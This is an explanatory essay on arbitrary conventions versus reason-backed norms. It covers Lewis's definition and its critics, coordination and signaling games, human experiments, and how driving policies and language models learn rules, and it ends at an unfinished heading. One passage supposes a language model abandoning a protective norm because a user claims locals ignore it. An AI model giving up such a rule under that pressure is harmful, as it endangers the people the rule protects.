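# Arbitrary conventions and what it means for an AI to share human norms

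## Norms, coordination games and how models learn rules

A norm is a standard that members of a group use to judge whether conduct is acceptable, as with table manners, spelling and keeping promises. Some norms could easily have been different. Americans drive on the right and Singaporeans on the left, and neither side is wrong. Other norms seem to rest on reasons that do not depend on custom. Drivers in both countries must not hit pedestrians, for example, and it is hard to imagine a country doing just as well with the opposite rule. Philosophers call a norm like which side of the road to drive on a convention, and they study conventions using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers want AI systems to act within human norms, and the systems learn both kinds of norm from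 much the same material.

If an AI system learns to drive in Boston and its owner then ships it to Singapore, it should drop the rule "keep right" but still follow the rule "do not hit pedestrians". In Boston, the two rules look alike because nearly every driver obeys both, the police enforce both, and a car that breaks either one is likely to hurt somebody. What would the system need to have learned in Boston to treat them differently in Singapore?

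Companies already face a version of this problem. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced in April that its software had begun to drive in London with trained specialists behind the wheel, after 170 million fully autonomous miles in the United States. Koopman points out in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that the company has to teach its cars more than driving on the left. Jaywalking, for example, is illegal in the United States but is not an offence in Britain, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on the London trials. Where people may cross therefore depends on the country, but drivers may not run them over in either one.

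### The driving game

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A child on the crossing is a reason to brake. Oncoming cars that keep to their right are a reason to keep right too, though this reason exists only because other drivers behave as they do.

Which side of the road to drive on is the standard example of a coordination problem, a situation in which people do well by coordinating their actions and there is more than one good way to do it. Drivers all have to choose the same side, but in other cases people have to do different things that fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. One person should ring back and the other should wait, since if both ring, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks.

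Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to their own left or right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash head-on if they don't. The table gives each driver 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a crash, with driver A's payoff first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of actions from which no one gains by changing their own action alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. If both keep right, a driver who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, and the same holds if both keep left. If one keeps left and the other right, either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching alone, so neither mismatched cell is an equilibrium.

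The payoffs give the drivers no way to choose between the two equilibria. Each equilibrium gives each driver a payoff of 1, and swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged. If keeping right gave each driver 2 instead, both could see that it was the better outcome. In the dropped call, the two people disagree about which equilibrium they want, because each would rather the other paid for the second call. The drivers have no such disagreement, but even a driver who knew every payoff, and knew that the other driver was perfectly rational, could not work out which way to steer.

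Suppose A thinks B will keep right with probability *p*. A's average payoff is then *p* for keeping right and 1 − *p* for keeping left, so A should keep right if *p* is above one half and left if it is below. At exactly one half A has no preference, which produces a third equilibrium in which both drivers in effect toss a coin. This equilibrium is a poor one because they crash half the time and average only one half each. A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, and a newcomer has to learn what other drivers do by watching the traffic, reading the law or asking someone. This dependence on what others do is central to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of convention.

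The choice of which side to drive on is arbitrary, in the sense that the other side would have served about as well, but people can die when a driver doesn't keep to the side everyone else has chosen. The ones and zeros in the game don't measure those stakes. If each 0 is replaced with −1,000, which is closer to the truth about head-on crashes, the game has the same two equilibria and there is still no way to rank them.

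The rule against hitting pedestrians does not depend on *p*. If every other driver in Boston ran people down, a pedestrian hit by the next car would suffer just as much, and its driver would have the same reason to brake. The rule is therefore a reason-backed norm, one whose supporting reasons would remain if no one followed it.

### Driving systems that change sides

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) simulated something close to the Boston and Singapore case in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. For each city, they trained a driving policy (the program that picks the car's next move) to imitate human drivers recorded in 3,200 short traffic scenes. Then they tested each policy on the other city's roads with no further training. In one scene the Singapore policy kept left in Boston, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.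 The Boston policy made the mirror-image mistake in Singapore. The recorded drivers had both kept to one side and avoided collisions, but in these scenes the policies kept to the side they had learned even though it led to a collision.

Such scenes account for little of the trouble. The Boston policy reached its goal in 55.77% of scenes in Boston and 42.25% in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic drove on the right, as in Boston, success rose only to 43.96%. A system moved to another country therefore has much to relearn besides which side of the road to use. Under 4% of the Singapore scenes involved a collision of any kind. The most common failure was running off the road, which happened without a collision in a third of all the scenes there, and Singapore's narrower lanes were one cause.

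The same team then let the imitating policy practise on a map of the new city, with copies of itself driving the other cars. A car gained 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. The training also kept the policy close to its original, human-like behaviour. The reward did not specify which side to drive on, yet in the Boston scene the retrained cars kept right and all reached their goals. Success in Singapore rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which version of the policy the team picked. The driving game suggests that the collision penalty gives cars a reason to drive on the same side, and that the map, which includes the direction of traffic, determines which side that is.

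*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy without human recordings from the start. The policy learned by trial and error among copies of itself and scripted cars and pedestrians. On a measure of how closely its driving in Singapore resembled real traffic, a version trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747, and a version whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Each score comes from about 100 scenes, so the two are effectively tied. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to follow the local lane layout rather than keep to a fixed side of the road, and the result supports that conclusion.

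It leaves open, though, how a system could find out the local side for itself. In the simulator, each lane is labelled with its direction of travel, and a car that drives against it loses reward. Someone had already written the convention into the map. The policy learned a conditional rule, "drive the way this lane runs", which works in either country as long as the lanes are labelled.

The British company Wayve works without such detailed maps. Wayve (2025) reports that its model drove in 90 cities, under human supervision, with no region-specific logic. The drives included Montana and rural Italy, where traffic keeps right, and Yokohama, where it keeps left. Presumably the model inferred which side to use from the road and the cars on it. According to *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025), however, the company had needed 500 hours of American driving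 data, gathered over eight weeks, to bring its system close to its British standard on American roads. Those hours covered everything the system had to learn, including road signs, right turns on red and freeway merging, so they do not show how much data it needed just to switch sides.

### How a language model picks up norms

Driving systems are a convenient case because the two rules are easy to tell apart. Most discussion of AI and human norms concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which have to deal with forms of address, privacy, humour, contracts and much else. No one gives these models a list of the local conventions. They pick up norms in four main ways.

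Most of what a model knows about norms comes from predicting human text. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of writing. To do this well, it has to capture regularities in what people do, praise, excuse and complain about. A driving manual, a court report and an angry post about a cyclist all help. The method closely resembles the imitation that Wang and colleagues used, but an important difference is that text often includes people's reasons. Some texts explain that the side of the road people drive on is a matter of custom, whereas a recording of Boston traffic shows only cars on the right.

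Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A separate program learns to predict these judgements, and developers use its predictions to train the language model to give answers that would score well. The ratings don't include reasons. Suppose a rater marks down an answer that tells a visitor to keep left in Boston, and also marks down one that advises speeding through a crossing. The model receives the same kind of signal both times, so it has to learn from another source that the answers were bad for different reasons.

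Written principles can supply some of what ratings leave out. A developer writes a document on how the model should behave, has a model use it to criticise and rewrite answers or to grade them, and then trains on the results. The document may only list rules, or it may also give the reasons for them. A developer could in principle write "follow local traffic law, because other drivers rely on it" next to "do not endanger people, whatever local drivers do". Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a model trained on the explanation behaves differently from one trained on the rules alone.

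The last source is the conversation itself. A model can pick up a norm from an instruction by the company that runs the service, a remark that the user lives in Singapore, or the tone colleagues use in a forwarded email. None of this changes the model's stored parameters, and unless the system keeps notes, the effect ends with the conversation. For conventions, this information often matters most because it bears on what the people concerned actually do. In the driving game, it is evidence about *p*. But a user can also write that nobody around here stops for pedestrians, and a model that adjusted to that as readily as to a claim about which side of the road people drive on would drop a rule it should keep.

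### Two questions about alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions, values and norms. Human norms include both conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and norms that protect people, such as driving safely around pedestrians. Should an aligned system hold every norm of its community in the same way, or should it follow some only because, and only as long as, the people around it do? The answer depends on whether the two kinds of norm can be separated, and many ordinary rules look like a mixture. A speed limit outside a school protects children, but the exact number could have been a little higher or lower.

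Even if everyone agreed on what a model should learn, there would still be a question of method. A self-driving car that always keeps right and one that keeps right because oncoming traffic does will behave identically as long as both stay in Boston. Developers who care about the difference would need to know which kinds of training produce each car, and how to tell which one they had built without sending it to a place like Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

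## What makes a rule a convention: Lewis's definition

Two people rowing a boat have to pull their oars at the same time, and they usually do so without discussing it. Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), called this a convention, although neither rower had promised the other anything. Each pulls when he does because he expects the other to pull then too. Hume thought property began the same way. One person leaves another's goods alone because he benefits from doing so as long as the other does the same, and the rule slowly gains force as people repeatedly find that breaking it is inconvenient. Hume thought promises could not have started the process, because promising itself rests on convention.

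The American philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a definition in *Convention* (1969). Lewis points out that it matters little how fast the rowers go, provided they keep the same rhythm. If they lose it, the boat slows down and they may hit something. Lewis counts the rhythm as a convention even though it would be hard to put into words and lasts only a few minutes between two people.

Some conventions begin with a promise and then outlast it. In another of Lewis's examples, four campers keep covering the same ground when they look for firewood, so they agree that each will take one direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced the man who went north. The newcomer goes north too, because none of the others search there.

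Lewis wanted an account of convention that didn't depend on agreements because he hoped to apply it to language. As Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention*, people could not have agreed on the first conventions of language without already having a language to agree in.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition concerns a regularity in behaviour, R, among members of a population who keep meeting the same kind of situation. In the driving example, R is keeping right, the population is American drivers, and the situation is meeting oncoming traffic. R is a convention if five things are true and are common knowledge in the population:

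1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R.
3. People's preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Everyone wants general conformity to R, as long as no more than one person is failing to conform.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

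Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions, so one drunk on the wrong side of the road does not abolish the convention.

The conformity clause requires that people actually follow the rule. Suppose a government announces that traffic will keep left from Monday. All the drivers believe that the others will comply, but on Monday each absent-mindedly keeps right. They have the expectations and preferences that a convention of keeping left requires. Without the conformity clause, keeping left could count as the country's convention on a day when nobody did it.

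*Expectation.* Suppose instead that every car drifts slightly to the right, and that drivers let it drift without considering what other drivers will do. They would pass each other safely, but by luck. Lepore and Stone give an example from nature of coordination without the right kind of expectation. A honeybee's "waggle dance" directs other bees to nectar, and a different dance could have done the same job. But the bees' coordination is probably innate. They do not need to form expectations about one another, and they may be unable to dance any other way, so Lewis's definition does not fit them.

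*Similar preferences.* Drivers do not have to agree perfectly about which rule is best. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet but favour slightly different places. Their payoffs from any one outcome differ by at most 0.5, while payoffs from different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5, and Lewis regards that as close enough. Suppose instead that keeping left is worth 10 to driver A and 1 to driver B, keeping right is worth 1 to A and 10 to B, and a crash is worth 0 to both. Each would still rather match the other than crash, but they disagree strongly about which rule to follow. Without this clause, a rule that one side forced on the other could count as a convention as long as the losers preferred it to a crash.

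*Preference for general conformity.* This clause covers a driver's own conduct and everybody else's. When other American drivers keep right, each driver wants to do the same and wants anyone about to keep left to move over. Repair shop owners might keep right for their own safety but be glad if a stranger did not, because crashes bring them business. If everyone had preferences like these, they would drive as Americans do, but Lewis would not say that they had a convention.

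The last clause of Lewis's definition requires a convention to have an alternative that people would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. Keeping left is such an alternative to keeping right. Looking at the road meets the rest of the definition, since all drivers do it, expect and want one another to do it, and would want a lone exception to fall into line. But it is not a convention, because nobody would want all drivers to look at the back seat, even if nearly all of them already did. The rule against hitting pedestrians is not a convention for the same reason. The alternative need not be quite as good as the actual rule. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. The person called could have done it instead, or the older of the two, with only a little more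 inconvenience.

Something is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose each driver thought that all the others kept right out of habit and would continue to do so no matter what other drivers did. All five clauses could be true, but each driver would be wrong about why the others kept right.

Common knowledge involves endless levels of knowing what others know, which seems like more than anyone has. Lewis concedes that people rarely form expectations about expectations beyond about the fourth level. Shared evidence can give them some of these levels. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen nobody keep left can infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same and drawn the same conclusion. Critics including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement anyway, according to the Stanford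 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It seems the easiest part of the definition to give up, because drivers who simply expected others to keep right would have all the reason they needed to do the same.

### Stricter than an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no one would gain by changing only their own action. Lewis adds the condition that no one would gain if any one other person changed theirs. He calls a combination of actions that meets both conditions a coordination equilibrium.

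Lewis illustrates the difference with a party at which everyone dresses alike. If every guest wants to match and wants the others to match, their dress code is a convention. But suppose that many of them are nasty people who want to dress like the majority and also want a few badly dressed guests to sneer at. Everyone still dresses alike, and this is an equilibrium because no guest would gain by dressing differently. But the nasty guests wish that somebody else, perhaps their worst enemy, had worn the wrong thing, so Lewis does not call this a convention.

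The Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium that fails in a similar way. Two suspects can each confess or stay silent. In Lewis's version, each gets −8 if both confess. A suspect who alone switched to silence would get −10, so neither has a reason to switch, and mutual confession is stable. But each would get −1 if the other alone had stayed silent, so each wishes the other had acted differently.

The driving game's third equilibrium, in which both drivers toss a coin, fails for a different reason. A driver who stopped tossing and picked a side would be no worse off. Lewis requires that anyone who departs alone from a convention be worse off, and that a coordination problem have at least two equilibria that meet this condition.

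Lewis expected some readers to insist that the sneering guests did have a convention. He answered that he had set out to analyse only his own concept of convention. That is a fair reply, but his critics found many ordinary conventions that the definition seemed to leave out.

### Rules that few people keep

In 1989, Margaret Gilbert described a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few members still send them. Under Lewis's definition this isn't a convention, because nearly everyone has to conform. Gilbert also objects that people think they *ought* to follow their conventions, whereas Lewis's clauses mention only what people do, expect and prefer. Drivers could satisfy every clause without anyone thinking that a person who drove on the other side of the road had done anything wrong.

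Lewis had anticipated the second complaint. Once a convention exists, people can see that others expect them to conform and want them to, and that conforming also serves their own preferences. Other things being equal, Lewis argues, a person ought to do what satisfies both. Someone who fails to will tend to meet with reproach or distrust. Conventions therefore tend to become norms. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough to make this part of what a convention *is*. She is right about that, but Lewis can accept the point and treat the sense of obligation as something that conventions usually produce. (Whether people have a moral duty to follow them is a further question.)

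Amadae (2011) makes a broader version of the complaint in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*. Game theory assumes that agents abandon a rule whenever breaking it would serve them better, and Amadae thinks this leaves out people who keep a rule because they consider it appropriate. The criticism applies less to keeping right in heavy traffic, where breaking the rule means a crash. It matters more on an empty road at night, where a driver could safely keep left for a moment but most drivers would still feel that they shouldn't.

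Gilbert herself proposes that a convention is a principle that members of a group jointly accept and hold one another to, which covers the thank-you notes. In *On convention*, Marmor (1996) objects that this definition covers too much, because joint acceptance does not distinguish conventions from many other rules. For example, a town could jointly accept a rule against running people over, and Gilbert's account would not distinguish it from the rule about which side to drive on. Gilbert later took a milder view, writing that the two accounts were compatible and that neither should be ignored.

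The thank-you notes are probably best described as a norm that is no longer a convention. A guest can no longer reason that they should send a note because the other guests will. A host may still be hurt not to get one, which is a reason to write, but it would be a reason even if no other guest had ever written one.

### Does a convention need an alternative?

Tyler Burge (1975) accepted that every convention has an alternative but denied that people have to know about it. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. Their words are surely as conventional as anyone else's, but Lewis's definition excludes them because it requires common knowledge that an alternative exists.

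For Burge, a convention is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident rather than by any law of biology, psychology or society, and because people could have learned a different one, with about as much effort, that served roughly the same purpose. Lewis's definition can accommodate this by still requiring that an alternative exist but no longer requiring people to know that it does. Asking people is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether their rule could have been different.

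Seumas Miller (2001) went further and denied that a convention needs an alternative at all. His example comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the payoffs for two hunters, A's first:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

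The hunters are in equilibrium whether both hunt stag or both hunt hares. Miller argues that only hunting stag could be a convention, since someone hunting hares does not care what the other hunter does. If so, hunting stag is a convention with no alternative that could also be a convention, and Lewis was wrong to require one.

Lewis, however, had explicitly said that hunting the smaller game (rabbits, in his version) could be a convention too. The conflict comes from a difference between his rough first definition and his final one. If both hunters are hunting hares and B alone switches to stag, B's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and A still gets 1. Neither gains, so hunting hares is a coordination equilibrium, as the rough definition requires. The final definition also requires A to *prefer* that B hunt hares, but A gets 1 either way. Miller is therefore right about the final wording, but Lewis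 could answer him with a small change, requiring only that nobody would prefer others to break the rule.

In driving, each person's reason to follow the practice depends on what the others do, and the alternative would have served about as well. The stag hunt has the first feature, because a hunter has reason to join only because the others will be there. It would be a stretch to say it has the second, since the hunters would get half as much from hares. How close in value the alternative has to be is a matter of degree.

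### Property and conflicts of interest

Robert Sugden argued against the idea that people who share a convention all want it followed. Suppose two people want the same object, worth 2, and each can fight for it ("Hawk") or be willing to share it ("Dove"). Two Doves split it, and a Hawk takes it all from a Dove. Suppose also that a fight leaves both worse off than giving way would have.

| | B plays Dove | B plays Hawk |
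|---|---|---|
| **A plays Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A plays Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia gives each fighter ½ instead of −1. With that number, playing Hawk would be better whatever the other person did, and the argument would not go through.)

Sugden's convention is that whoever already has the object plays Hawk and the other person plays Dove. The holder gets 2, and would get only 1 by offering to share. The other person gets 0, and would get −1 by fighting. Neither gains by changing alone, so people who often met in this situation could settle into the rule. But the person without the object would get 1 rather than 0 if the holder played Dove, so they don't want the holder to follow the rule. Respect for possession therefore fails Lewis's test for the same reason as the sneering guests' dress code.

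Lewis did discuss property, but he chose an easy case. He imagined people dividing up grazing land who never think it worth the trouble to take a neighbour's share. They only need to avoid using the same piece, so any division they settle into is a convention. Hume, by contrast, introduced the rule of property to restrain the love of gain, which he thought no other human passion was strong enough to control. Sugden's game, like Hume's account, includes the temptation to take what someone else holds.

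Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf both answer by dropping the clause about wanting general conformity, which Vanderschraaf thinks brings the definition closer to Hume's. The definition loses little without this clause. Two people who avoid a fight have still coordinated, and each acts as they do because of what they expect the other to do. There is also still an alternative rule, in which the newcomer plays Hawk and the holder plays Dove. It would be just as stable in the table, though in real life objects would then change hands at every meeting.

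### Copying without reasons

Ruth Millikan drops most of Lewis's conditions. *Language Conventions Made Simple* defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce, and that spreads partly because of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. People reproduce a pattern when they copy it in such a way that if the earlier case had been different, the later one would have been different too. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it isn't a convention. Eating with forks in one part of the world and chopsticks in another is a convention. Millikan doesn't require that a convention be widely followed or that people have any reason for following it.

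Lewis and Millikan differ on a child who picks up the local language without thinking about it. Lewis says that someone who conforms without a reason is not a party to the convention, while Millikan holds that unthinking imitation is enough. Millikan's account is more realistic about how most people came to shake hands or hold a fork.

It is less good at explaining why anyone should keep to a convention, or when they should stop. Swedes drove on the left until 1967. On the morning they switched to the right, all the precedents on Swedish roads were for keeping left. But drivers who expected the others to obey the new law had a decisive reason to keep right, because following precedent would have risked a fatal collision. Lewis's account explains both why they had kept left for so long and why they should all switch at once.

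### Conventions with oneself

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in *Convention for One* that a single person can have conventions, though everyone earlier in the debate assumed that they belong to groups. In one of her examples, Kate often wakes in the night and takes a pill she needs to take well before breakfast. Later she can't remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a sign that she has. An upright bottle could just as well have meant "taken". The earlier Kate and the later Kate are in effect two players who both want the sign to have the same meaning and don't mind which meaning that is.

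Other examples involve no signs. Tori has to feed her three cats once a day and tends to forget whether she has done it, so she always feeds them just before bed. Ryan's chicken coop has two doors, and in winter he always uses the front one, which keeps the snow trampled down on that path.

Marmor argued in 1996 that a person cannot have a convention with themselves, because coordination problems arise when people do not know what others will do, and people do know their own past behaviour. O'Connor answers that people forget, and that even when they could remember, a fixed habit takes less effort. In 1975 Lewis had compared one man at different times to a population, but he seems to have thought the case unusual and not literally a convention.

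Kate's example fits Lewis's definition well, but Ryan's is less convincing. Kate tips the bottle because she expects her later self to read it in a certain way, and her later self reads it that way because she expects the earlier one to have tipped it for that reason. Ryan needs no such expectations. He uses the front door on the second morning because the snow there is already flat, and he would have the same reason if a deer had flattened it. O'Connor accepts that some of the cases are borderline and that convention has no sharp boundary.

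O'Connor admits to having no decisive reply to someone who insists that conventions are social by definition. But the group matters little in Lewis's definition, which requires that several decisions fit together and that whoever makes one of them cannot simply look up the others. This usually happens in groups. Private conventions tend to be easier to change, since Tori could decide tonight to feed the cats in the mornings from now on, while a country needs years to change which side of the road it drives on. Most shared conventions also carry a sense of obligation, but O'Connor finds little or none in these examples. Kate's convention is not a norm, because no community judges her if she forgets to tip the bottle.

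### Reasons that come from other people

Lewis loosened the definition in 1975. He replaced the clause about wanting general conformity with a requirement that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform too. He made the change so that conventions of language could govern what people believe as well as what they do, but it also covers cases like Sugden's. Someone who expects owners to fight for their things has a good reason to leave those things alone, even while wishing owners were meeker.

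With that change, and with Burge's point that people may not know of the alternatives, the definition comes down to two requirements. People have reason to follow the rule because others follow it, and another rule would have served the same purpose. Sending thank-you notes fails the first requirement when hardly anyone does it, and the stag hunt arguably fails the second.

The first requirement can be hard to check when the state punishes people for breaking the rule. American drivers who keep left risk a fine as well as a collision, so they have a reason to keep right that does not depend on other drivers. Lewis checked by imagining that everyone else drove on the left while the police still enforced keeping right. He wrote that he would then drive on the left too, despite the police.

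## Signaling games: how arbitrary signs acquire meaning

Lewis hoped to apply his definition to language, but he started with a much simpler kind of sign. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a church sexton watches the British troops and hangs lanterns in the belfry to signal Paul Revere. No lanterns means the troops are staying home, one means they are coming by land, and two means they are coming by sea. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea any more than one does, but the signal works because both men connect it with the same thing.

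In a signaling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a sign, and a receiver who sees only the sign decides what to do.

### The smallest signaling game

In a simplified version of the game, the troops never stay home, and they are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere warns people about the land route or the sea route. Both men get a payoff of 1 if the warning matches the troops' route and 0 if it doesn't.

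The sexton's strategy specifies a signal for each route, so he has four to choose from. He can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. Revere also has four strategies, which are to read one lantern as land and two as sea, do the reverse, always warn of land, or always warn of sea. The table gives the average payoff, which is the same for both men.

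| | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexton: one = land, two = sea** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sexton: one = sea, two = land** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sexton: always one** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sexton: always two** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations of strategies score a perfect 1. Lewis called these signaling systems, and the two systems give each lantern signal opposite meanings. Either man would do worse if he alone changed his strategy, and the payoffs don't favour either system.

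The four cells at the bottom right are equilibria too. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere learns nothing by looking, so he may as well warn of the same route every night. If Revere does that, the sexton gains nothing by changing his signal. Game theorists call this pooling. Its payoff is only 0.5, and it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because either man could depart from it alone and be no worse off.

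Now suppose a new sexton arrives from a town where two lanterns mean land. He sees the troops leave by land and hangs two lanterns, and Revere warns everybody that they are coming by sea. The two men fail whichever way the troops go. Both want the warning to be right, and each would score 1 with a partner from his own town. They would do better if Revere ignored the lanterns, which would get them 0.5.

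A more skilled sexton would do more harm. If the new sexton misjudged the route one night in ten, Revere's warning would be right on those nights and wrong on the rest, whereas if he never misjudged it, every warning would be wrong. Goodwill wouldn't fix the mismatch either. If both men noticed the problem and each switched to the other's code, they would be mismatched again. One of them has to find out which code the other is using and adopt it while the other keeps his.

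With more states, a mismatch can be harder to spot. Three signals can stand for three states in six ways, so if the sexton uses one code, Revere could be using any of the other five. In three of these cases, they agree about one signal and succeed a third of the time, so their failures might look like bad luck.

LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms measures what a signal conveys by comparing the probability of a state before and after the signal. A lantern from a sexton with a fixed code raises the probability of one route from 1/2 to 1, and this doubling counts as one bit of information. A sexton who always hangs one lantern conveys zero bits. By this measure, the mismatched sexton's lanterns still carry one bit about the route, and anyone who knew his code could read it.

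### How a code can arise without agreement

To explain how people settle on a code, Lewis assumed that they are rational, have common knowledge and notice the same salient options. Skyrms's models show that a code can emerge under much weaker assumptions.

Imagine the sexton has two urns, one for each route. Each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". He draws from the urn for the route he sees and hangs the number of lanterns marked on the ball. Revere has an urn for each signal, each starting with a "land" ball and a "sea" ball, and he draws his warning in the same way. Each man then returns his ball to its urn and, if the warning was right, adds another of the same kind. Neither man has to know that he is playing a game with anyone.

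At first they succeed half the time. Suppose they first succeed, by accident, when the troops go by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere warns of land. The chance that the sexton will hang one lantern the next time the troops go by land rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that Revere will read one lantern as land. Revere is now less likely to read one lantern as sea, so when the troops next go by sea, the men have a 1/4 chance of succeeding with two lanterns but only a 1/6 chance with one. Their next success is therefore likely to strengthen the same code.

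Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that, with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds in this process approaches 100% with probability 1. The two codes are equally likely to emerge, so chance alone decides what one lantern comes to mean.

Evolution can also give signals meaning. In the standard model, strategies that do better than the population average become more common and those that do worse become rarer. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that, with two equally likely states, nearly every starting mixture of strategies leads to one of the two perfect signaling systems.

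These guarantees fail when the states are not equally likely. Suppose the troops come by sea 90% of the time. A Revere who always warns of the sea is right 90% of the time without looking at the belfry, so attending to the lanterns can raise his accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Huttegger and colleagues show that in some populations, receivers then evolve to always choose the act that suits the more likely state. If a few individuals in both populations keep switching strategies at random, at equal rates, nearly all populations reach a perfect signaling system.

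With three or more equally likely states, players can also get stuck with a code that only partly works. A sender might use signal A for both of the first two states and use B and C interchangeably for the third. The receiver then has to guess between two acts after A but is always right after B or C, so the pair succeeds two thirds of the time. Neither player has an unused signal that could improve the code. *How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2021) summarises simulations in which simple reinforcement fell short of a perfect code in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. Argiento and colleagues had left open whether learners could stay with such a code for good, and *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proved that they can.

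A population may not need a single code. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) found that when simulated agents could choose their partners, some solved their communication problem by staying with partners who suited them.

### Experiments with people

In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had people play these games for money. They ran 20 sessions, each with six students as senders and six as receivers. In each round the computer paired every sender with a random receiver and showed the sender a symbol, such as @ or !. The sender chose a signal, such as # or %, and the receiver guessed the symbol from it. The players then learned only how their own pair had done. To avoid hinting at a particular code, the researchers picked symbols with no natural order or obvious connection and shuffled their positions on the screen.

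Each game lasted 60 rounds. In all four groups with equally likely symbols, most players were following a shared code by about round 30. Different groups settled on different codes, as one would expect if the choice was arbitrary.

As the theory predicts, groups had more trouble developing a code when one symbol was much more common. When one symbol came up 70% of the time, seven of eight groups developed a code, and their receivers were right about 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. When it came up 90% of the time, only four of eight groups developed one. With three equally likely symbols, only three of ten groups reached a reliable code, but most of the others were doing better than chance and still improving when the game ended.

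These people learned too quickly to have been adding balls to urns. When Bruner and colleagues simulated the same set-up, urn learners needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best possible score with two states, and 43,993 with three. Cochran and Barrett ran similar experiments, in which seven of eight groups with two states and two signals approached a shared code. Around 90% of players repeated the choice that had brought their first success, whereas urn learners would do so two thirds of the time. The players seemed to keep a choice that worked and drop it only after it had failed several times in a row. Learning this way is fast, and it prevents a single mistake from disrupting a code that everyone else is using.

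A group can fail to settle on a shared code if people are too stubborn. In one of Cochran and Barrett's failed sessions, several senders playing for real money clung to codes that contradicted one another, like the two sextons. The group succeeded only 53% of the time over 60 rounds, about as often as it would have by guessing.

The experiments show that people can give meaningless marks a shared meaning without discussing it. But all the players already spoke a language and knew what a signal was for, so the results can't explain how the first signals arose.

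Outside the laboratory, people usually build new conventions out of words they already have. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2017), in *Convention-formation in iterated reference games*, studied 67 pairs of people who communicated through an online chat box. Both people in a pair saw the same 12 abstract figures made of geometric shapes, but in different orders. One person described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and they did this six times. Descriptions averaged about 20 words per figure in the first round and became much shorter as people dropped whole clauses as well as small words. A pair might end up calling a figure just "the dancer".

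To test whether these names were arbitrary and stable, Hawkins and colleagues measured how varied each pair's vocabulary was, then shuffled the messages among pairs, keeping each message in its original round. The measure rose from 4.36 to about 4.9 because each pair had its own names and kept to them. Shuffling would have made no difference if every pair had converged on the same best name, or if pairs had kept changing their names. The names were still less arbitrary than # and %, since "dancer" only works for a figure that looks at least a little like one.

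Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each person assumes the other already knows the right words. If A says "dancer" and B picks a figure, A takes B's choice as evidence of what "dancer" means here, and B learns from A in the same way. In their computer model, two agents that start out not knowing what the words mean reach a shared vocabulary because each makes this assumption.

### From signs to sentences

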